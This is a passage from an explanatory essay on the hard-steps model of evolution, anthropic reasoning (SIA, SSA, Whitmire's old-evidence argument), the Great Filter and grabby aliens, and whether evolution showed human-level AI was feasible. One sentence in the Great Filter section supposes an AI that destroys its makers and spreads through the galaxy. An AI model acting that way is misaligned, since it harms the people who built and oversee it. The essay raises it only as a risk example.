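Watson took *L* as 5.7 Ga and put the arrival of humans at 0.8*L*, or 4.56 Ga. Without delays, the best fit is four hard steps. With delays totalling 1.5 Ga, the best fit falls to about 2.7 steps, the solution for *n* in 4.56(*n* + 1) = 5.7*n* + 1.5. Watson suggested that the steps were oxygenic photosynthesis, eukaryogenesis and the emergence of humans.

The result is sensitive to delays that he could estimate only roughly. Delays of 3.4 Ga would leave just one hard step. Even with his figure of 1.5 Ga, *n* falls to 1.6 if Earth stays habitable for another 1.87 Ga, the longest of Haqq-Misra and Wolf's forecasts. But a single hard step could still make intelligent life very rare.

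### Catastrophes, dead ends and codes

Watson's formula still spreads the steps evenly over the time outside the delays. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall showed that hard steps can be very unevenly spaced if catastrophes sometimes undo them.

In one model, evolution is a chain of states in which a rare random event moves life to the next state and a catastrophe sends it back to an earlier one. One version had six hard steps, each with an expected transition time 1,000 times the habitable window. A catastrophe returned life to the start unless it had already completed the first three steps. With an average of five catastrophes per window, the early steps came slightly sooner than usual. With 100, the first three happened almost together, and the others were spread evenly over the remaining time.

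Observers exist only where life got through its vulnerable stages before the next catastrophe, so they will find that those stages were short. This is true even though the catastrophes do not make the steps easier and reduce the chance that a planet will complete them. The cluster of transitions before the first bacteria-like cells could therefore include several hard steps, a possibility Watson had ruled out.

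If complex life is more vulnerable than simple life, the steps come closer together towards the present. Land plants, land vertebrates, larger brains and language all appeared within about the last 0.5 Ga, and several could have been hard steps. Dead ends have a similar effect, because if life can settle permanently into a form that blocks the next step, observers will find that the step happened before life became stuck.

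Some astronomers had proposed that catastrophes such as gamma-ray bursts, rather than hard steps, held back life across the galaxy until they became less frequent. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall tested this with five easy steps, which would finish in time on 97 per cent of planets if there were no catastrophes. In this test, any steps that the catastrophes could not affect happened early. This does not fit Earth well, because gamma-ray bursts mainly threaten life on land and in shallow water, yet eukaryotes took more than 1 Ga to evolve in the oceans.

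Adding catastrophes makes the hard-steps model harder to test. If hard steps can be evenly spaced, clustered or accelerating, almost any set of dates is compatible with the model, so the dates provide little evidence for or against it.

An explanation of why a step is difficult would not depend on when it happened. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) propose such an explanation for the genetic code and symbolic language in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*. Genes are useless without machinery to translate them, but genes also specify that machinery. Symbols are likewise useless until a group shares rules for interpreting them. In both cases, the code and its interpreter have to develop together.

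Prokopenko and colleagues used game theory to study how molecules or speakers might come to share a code. They argue that evolution has to follow a narrow path, and that small errors can push it into a stable state without a code. They conjecture that the genetic code could therefore have been very unlikely even though it appeared early, because it had to arise before simpler systems became established. Researchers would need to know how narrow the path is to calculate an expected transition time.

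### Does Earth's history apply to other planets?

The astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver says that even if the steps to humans were hard on Earth, this cannot show how common intelligent life is elsewhere. Debating Hanson in letters to Inference (2022), he argued that human-like intelligence is a trait of one species, and that we have no more reason to expect it on another planet than to expect Asian elephants there.

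Hanson gave two reasons why Earth's history is informative. He let *R* be a planet's chance of producing life that can control nuclear power and travel in space. Planets with a high *R* produce such life more often, so Earth is like a random draw from all planets, weighted by *R*. Hanson assumed that *R* has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Weighting by *R* then raises the median from e^μ to e^(μ + σ²) and leaves σ unchanged. Only one draw in 500 lies more than 3.09σ from the new median on the logarithmic scale.

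If planets where intelligent life evolves much more easily than on Earth were common, we would probably be living on one. This limits how much easier other planets can be. However widely planets vary, there is only about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the median planet's *R* is more than 11 times Earth's, or that the average is more than about 120 times Earth's. The exact limits depend on the lognormal assumption, but the general point does not. So if Earth's chance was one in a trillion, intelligent life must be very rare elsewhere too.

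Hanson's other reason was that no visible civilisation has spread across our galaxy. He assumed that life at our level has at least a one-in-a-million chance of becoming permanently visible across its galaxy within ten million years. He inferred that fewer than 5 in 1,000 of our galaxy's 2 × 10¹¹ stars had produced life at our level by ten million years ago. This limit is loose because it allows for an expected 1,000 visible civilisations. Allowing for five visible civilisations would make it 200 times lower. Even the lower limit is far above one in a trillion, and it depends on a guess about how often civilisations become visible.

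Lineweaver answered by applying Hanson's first argument to species instead of planets. Humans reached our level of technology and no other species did, so the human success rate is not typical of species. He also objected to the category of "advanced life" because our closest relatives in the universe are on Earth, so a category that excludes chimpanzees is unlikely to include anything on another planet. Animals on continents without human ancestors had tens of millions of years to evolve human-like intelligence, and none did.

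The disagreement is partly about whether unrelated forms of life can evolve the same abilities. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times on Earth, which suggests that natural selection can produce similar results repeatedly. Lineweaver pointed out that features inherited from a common ancestor, which life on another planet would not share, might explain such cases. Mills and colleagues note that crows and octopuses use tools, so parts of human intelligence have evolved more than once, but this does not show that the whole combination is likely. Lineweaver expects nothing human-like elsewhere, but he bases this on the many accidents that evolution depends on rather than on its timing.

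### Oxygen on other planets

Observations of other planets could test the two views without a correction for observer selection, because our existence does not depend on what happened there. Watson thinks life may be common, so astronomers may find planets with air like that of the early Earth, before oxygen built up. But if oxygenic photosynthesis was a hard step, they should almost never find planets with oxygen-rich air produced by life. Mills and colleagues expect planets with such air to be common, though younger planets should resemble the early Earth and older ones the modern Earth.

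Oxygen alone would not prove that a planet has life, because it can also build up without life. For example, a planet can lose hydrogen from its water to space and keep the oxygen. Watson therefore recommends looking for oxygen together with methane. The two gases react with each other, so finding both suggests that something is continually replacing them. The Galileo spacecraft detected this combination when it observed Earth.

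A lack of oxygen could help show whether photosynthesis is hard to evolve only on planets that have life and have been habitable long enough for oxygen to build up. Even there, it could mean either that photosynthesis never evolved or that the planet's geology kept consuming the oxygen. Finding oxygen and methane on many planets would be strong evidence that oxygenic photosynthesis is not a hard step, though eukaryogenesis or intelligence could still be one. Watson told Nautilus that astronomers should learn which view is right sometime this century.

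## How our existence counts as evidence, and what follows for humanity's future

Until astronomers can survey other planets for oxygen, the case that intelligent life is rare depends on Earth's history and on how we interpret our own existence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that our existence is no evidence about how common intelligent life is, because all observers find themselves on a planet where intelligent life evolved, however few such planets there are. Their result changes completely without this assumption.

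### The self-indication assumption

The main alternative is the self-indication assumption (SIA), the rule that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. If one possible universe contains 10 civilisations, another contains 10 billion, and the two are otherwise equally plausible, SIA makes the second a billion times more probable than the first.

The 2021 paper divides the likelihood of each set of rates by *P*, the probability that all the steps finish in time. For a fixed number of planets, the expected number of civilisations is proportional to *P*, so SIA multiplies by *P* again:

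(likelihood / *P*) × *P* = likelihood

This brings back the uncorrected likelihood, which falls towards zero as a step gets slower. In the earlier example of a single step that took 4.2 Ga in a window of 5.2 Ga, an expected transition time of 10¹⁰ Ga fits almost a billion times worse under SIA than one of 4.2 Ga. In a hand calculation with the paper's prior, the probability that a planet has less than a 1 per cent chance of success drops from about 77 per cent to about 1 per cent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found the same effect in their own model, where SIA ruled out extremely slow rates.

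They chose not to adopt SIA because it favours any theory that implies a large enough population. It makes an enormous or infinite universe almost certain before any observations are made. It would also make it hard to refute a theory that every planet has a vast number of copies of itself on "other planes". Philosophers call this the presumptuous philosopher problem, after an imagined philosopher who tells physicists that they need not test two theories because one of them implies more people.

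The best case for SIA starts with smaller examples. Suppose an experimenter flips a fair coin and creates one person if it lands tails, or two if it lands heads. If the experimenter repeats this many times, about two thirds of the people created will exist because the coin landed heads. So someone who knows only that they are one of these people has good reason to think heads twice as likely as tails, which is what SIA implies.

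SIA also blocks the doomsday argument, which tries to predict humanity's future from a person's place in the order of all human births. About 50 billion people came before us. If humanity will total either 100 billion or 100 trillion people, and each of us is equally likely to be any of them, our place in the order is 1,000 times more probable under the smaller total. SIA favours the larger total by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. Many people find the doomsday argument as hard to believe as the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion, so rejecting SIA has a drawback too.

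### Life on Earth as old evidence

The physicist Daniel Whitmire reaches a conclusion like SIA's by a different route. Carter gave the existence of life on Earth a probability of 1 under every hypothesis, since we already know about it. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, objects that by the same reasoning we could learn nothing about whether a coin is fair from seeing it land heads three times in a row. He argues that we should judge such "old evidence" by how probable it was before it happened.

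He calls abiogenesis easy if it typically takes much less time than a planet stays habitable, and hard if it typically takes much more. Before life began, the chance that it would appear on Earth was close to 1 if abiogenesis is easy, and less than 1 in 10 if it is hard. Starting from even odds, the fact that life did appear raises the probability that abiogenesis is easy to at least 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91.

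The weak point in Whitmire's argument is that it treats the young Earth as a typical lifeless planet. That would be right if someone had picked Earth at random before knowing whether life would start there. But we are considering Earth because we live on it, and we could not have lived on a planet where life failed to start. The coin toss is different because a person who tossed tails would still be there to report it.

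Whitmire's closest analogy is a person's own conception. He puts the yearly chance of conception at 85 per cent without contraception and 1 per cent with it, so if you start from even odds, you can be 99 per cent sure that your parents were not using any. But both kinds of couple exist, and most children come from couples who use no contraception, whereas easy and hard abiogenesis are rival claims about all Earth-like planets, and only one is true. Favouring the easy hypothesis because it gives any particular planet a better chance of life means weighting hypotheses as SIA does, so Whitmire's argument needs much the same defence as SIA.

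In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Baak and Snoek (2026) draw a weaker conclusion from Whitmire's argument. They reject only theories that give the observable universe less than a 5 per cent chance of containing at least one civilisation. If the expected number of civilisations is *n*, that chance is 1 − e⁻ⁿ, which is below 5 per cent when *n* is less than 0.051. But the universe may extend far beyond the part we can see. If it does, civilisations could arise somewhere even if they were extremely rare, and each would probably be alone in its own observable region.

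### Conditioning on everything we know

Brewer and colleagues propose a method that uses all of an observer's evidence without favouring crowded universes. They imagine a reasoner called Alice and ask how probable it is that someone with exactly her memories exists, and that she is the one picked at random from all observers. If there are *M* observers, and each has a tiny chance ε of having Alice's memories, the probability is

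ε*M* × 1/*M* = ε

The number of observers cancels, provided there is at least one. Alice's existence is therefore evidence only that the universe was likely to produce somebody. With *N* suitable planets, each with a chance *p* of producing observers, the likelihood of her existence is proportional to 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This value barely changes until *p* falls below about 1/*N*. In a universe with 10²² suitable planets, Alice's existence would be almost exactly as likely if the chance per planet were 10⁻²⁰ as if it were one in ten. If the chance were 10⁻²⁴, her existence would be about 100 times less likely.

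The date of life's origin changes this only a little. If life took 0.5 Ga of an available 10 Ga to appear, the best-fitting rate is about seven times more probable than a very slow one. Even slower rates fit equally well, until life becomes unlikely to arise anywhere. So this method supports the 2021 paper's treatment of our existence, except for rates so slow that nobody would be expected to exist.

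Picking Alice at random from all observers is a version of the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the rule that we should reason as if we were a random member of some group of observers. Critics object that SSA's results depend on which group you choose. Brewer and colleagues reply that the choice does not matter as long as the group is large enough for the question, though they leave a formal proof for later. Their method also leads to a mild form of the doomsday argument.

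### The Great Filter

These choices affect what we should expect for humanity because of an argument Hanson made in 1998. He listed nine stages between a suitable star system and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space, with humanity at the eighth. Our galaxy has billions of planets, many much older than Earth, yet we see no sign that anyone has reached the last stage. Hanson called whatever prevents this the Great Filter and asked how much of it humanity has already passed.

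The argument assumes that at least some civilisations would spread if they could. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended this assumption in *Where Are They?* (2008). Even if most civilisations stayed at home, one that spread would be enough, because self-copying probes travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light could reach the whole galaxy in about 20 million years. If interstellar travel is impossible in practice, the sky would look empty even if civilisations usually survived.

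A made-up example shows the trade-off between past and future. Suppose that our galaxy has 10¹⁰ suitable planets. One planet in a million reaches our stage if the past steps are easy, and one in 10¹⁴ does if they are hard. A civilisation at our stage has a 1 in 10 chance of spreading visibly if prospects are good, and a 1 in a million chance if they are poor. All four combinations start out equally likely.

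| Past steps | Prospects | Expected visible civilisations | Probability after seeing an empty sky | Probability if SIA is also applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Good | 1,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Easy | Poor | 0.01 | About 1/3 | Almost 1 |
| Hard | Good | 0.00001 | About 1/3 | About 10⁻⁸ |
| Hard | Poor | 10⁻¹⁰ | About 1/3 | About 10⁻⁸ |

The empty sky lowers the probability of good prospects from one half to one third. That probability would return to one half if biologists then showed that the past steps were hard, but would fall almost to zero if they showed that the steps were easy.

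Hanson thought most of the filter probably lay in the evolution of life and intelligence. He suggested nine hard biological steps, each with an expected transition time of about 30 Ga. He added a 1 per cent chance that a star system is suitable, and a 1 per cent chance that humanity avoids destroying itself or permanently banning colonisation. He meant these numbers only to illustrate how the whole filter could be explained.

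### Life on Mars

Bostrom hoped that Mars would turn out to be lifeless. If life had started independently on two planets in one solar system, it must have started on a great many others. Abiogenesis then could not be a large part of the filter, so more of it would probably lie ahead of us. Bostrom wrote that the remains of something like a vertebrate would be "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover". Complex fossils would be worse news than bacteria because they would show that more of the past steps were easy.

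The argument requires that life on Mars began independently of life on Earth. Meteorites can carry material between the two planets, so Martian microbes might be related to us, and then we would learn little from them about how easily life begins. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that any life on Mars will have appeared very early and will share an ancestor with life on Earth.

Finding microbes that arose independently of life on Earth would still not show how likely the later steps are. Someone who thinks the main obstacle was the origin of eukaryotes or human intelligence would therefore have little reason to worry more about humanity's future. Finding Mars lifeless would be only slightly good news, because Mars may have been unsuitable for life even if life starts easily elsewhere.

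### Does SIA put the filter ahead of us?

Katja Grace argued in *SIA doomsday: the filter is ahead* (2010) that, under SIA, we should already be worried. She imagined three equally likely worlds, each with three planets, and three stages of life, of which we are at the second. In each world, only one planet reaches the third stage. The filter stops the other two before the first stage in one world, between the first and second in another, and between the second and third in the last.

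The worlds have 3, 5 and 7 inhabited planet-stages in total, so SIA first weights them 3:5:7. But we know that we are at the middle stage, which 1, 1 and 3 planets reach, so the final odds are 1:1:3. The probability that the filter is ahead therefore rises from one third to three fifths. With a realistic number of planets, the 3 would be a huge number. In the example with 10¹⁰ planets, SIA likewise moves almost all the probability to easy past steps and poor prospects.

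*SIA won't doom you* objects that arguments about the filter depend on time, and we know roughly how old the galaxy is. Perhaps many civilisations are only now reaching our stage, and none has had time to spread. The hard-steps model makes this unlikely. With four steps, fewer than 1 per cent of the civilisations that had arisen on planets of Earth's age would have appeared in the last ten million years. A sudden recent change across the galaxy, such as a fall in the rate of sterilising explosions, could strengthen the objection.

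Another objection is that SIA, if accepted, could support the opposite conclusion. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* raises the possibility that advanced civilisations run computer simulations of people like us. Worlds where civilisations survive could then contain far more observers with our experiences than worlds where they perish, so SIA would favour survival. SIA would also imply that we are probably in a simulation, which many people will see as another reason to distrust it.

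Rejecting SIA does not entirely remove the worry. Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), compared three principles for reasoning about one's own place in the world. Two of them reliably implied that people underestimate the risk of human extinction. The results under the third, SSA, varied with the details of the model.

### Does rarity mean that humanity is safe?

Even if intelligent life is very rare, it does not follow that the filter is behind us and humanity is safe. In the four-way example, learning that the past steps were hard only returned the probability of good prospects to one half, its value before taking into account any evidence from the sky. This removed one reason for pessimism without adding a reason for optimism. Bostrom also warned that there could be a large filter both behind us and ahead of us.

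The Great Filter is also a poor guide to particular dangers. To explain an empty sky, a danger must stop almost every civilisation. Bostrom thought asteroids and supervolcanoes were unlikely candidates because some civilisations would escape them by luck. A danger that destroyed nine civilisations in ten would leave 1,000 survivors out of 10,000, so it would barely help to explain the empty sky, even though it would give us a 90 per cent chance of extinction.

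Some dangers could destroy us without explaining why we see no other civilisations. For example, an artificial intelligence that destroyed its makers and then spread through the galaxy might be as easy for other civilisations to see as its makers would have been. Estimates of the risk from war, disease or AI therefore have to come from studying those dangers directly.

### Are expanding civilisations the reason we are early?

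So far, we have assumed that the sky looks empty because almost nobody expands. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson and three co-authors argued instead that expanding civilisations may already fill much of the universe, but that we cannot see them yet.

The hard-steps power law implies that most civilisations should arise on very long-lived planets, far in the future, which makes us look surprisingly early. By one calculation, more than 99 per cent of civilisations would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 Ga.

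Their solution is that intelligent life has a deadline to evolve. In their model, some civilisations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light and prevent others from arising in the regions they take over, so anyone who evolves in an empty region must do so before they arrive. We don't see these civilisations because they expand so fast that their light reaches us only shortly before they do. Fitting the model to our own date gives an estimate that such civilisations now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that we could meet one in roughly 0.2 to 2 Ga.

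The puzzle is much smaller if planets do not stay habitable for so long. With six hard steps and a 10 Ga limit on habitability, we could still be among the earliest tenth of civilisations, which is not a great coincidence. If small stars never produce observers, as Kipping proposes, most of the later civilisations would not arise either. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* points out that Hanson and his co-authors implicitly relied on SSA by treating our date as typical.

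Their model gives another reason to hope that we detect no alien signals. Suppose that expanding civilisations develop from quiet ones, which last a million years on average. If even one other quiet civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy, then fewer than about 1 in 10,000 quiet civilisations can go on to expand. Detecting a radio signal from a neighbour would therefore suggest that humanity is unlikely to spread through space.

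### Did evolution show that human-level AI was possible?

The same selection effect complicates an old argument about artificial intelligence. Several writers had reasoned that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, skilled engineers should be able to as well. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examined the problem that we would find that intelligence had evolved on our planet even if it had failed to evolve on nearly all others. If our intelligence took astronomical luck, engineers can learn little from its existence about how hard it is to produce.

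They found that the strength of this objection depends on unresolved questions about observer selection. Under SIA, intelligence probably evolves easily, so the old argument largely holds. Without SIA, the timing of the steps and abilities that evolved more than once can still give the argument some support.

Hanson noted that the hard-steps model allows at most about one hard step in the last 100 million years of our ancestry. For example, if humanity's arrival was the last of four hard steps, the other three should be scattered over the previous 4.5 billion years, and the chance that any of them falls in the last 100 million years is about 6 per cent. Most of the luck would then have come much earlier, perhaps in the origin of life or of complex cells, which engineers do not need to repeat. But we cannot tell from the timing whether the final step to human intelligence was hard, and catastrophes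 could have caused several hard steps to happen close together.

Octopuses, crows and elephants are all intelligent, but the last common ancestor of all three was probably something like a flatworm. Our existence did not require octopuses to become clever, so their intelligence suggests that evolution can get that far from a simple nervous system without needing much luck. In slides on the subject, Shulman noted that human-level intelligence may also be easy to evolve, or that the step from clever animals to humans may be hard. The common ancestor may also have had an unusually adaptable kind of brain, which observers like us would find in their ancestry however rare it was.

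Even if intelligence evolves easily, copying its evolution could take a lot of computing power. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* reports Shulman and Bostrom's estimate that computers would need more than a century of progress at the pace of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) to match the computing power of the whole evolution of intelligence.

Engineers found a way to build AI that takes less computation than simulating evolution would. By 2026, AI systems could do much of the skilled intellectual work that the argument was about, so their abilities are now far better evidence of what is feasible than evolution is. This success does not show that intelligence evolves easily, because humans designed the systems and trained them on human writing.
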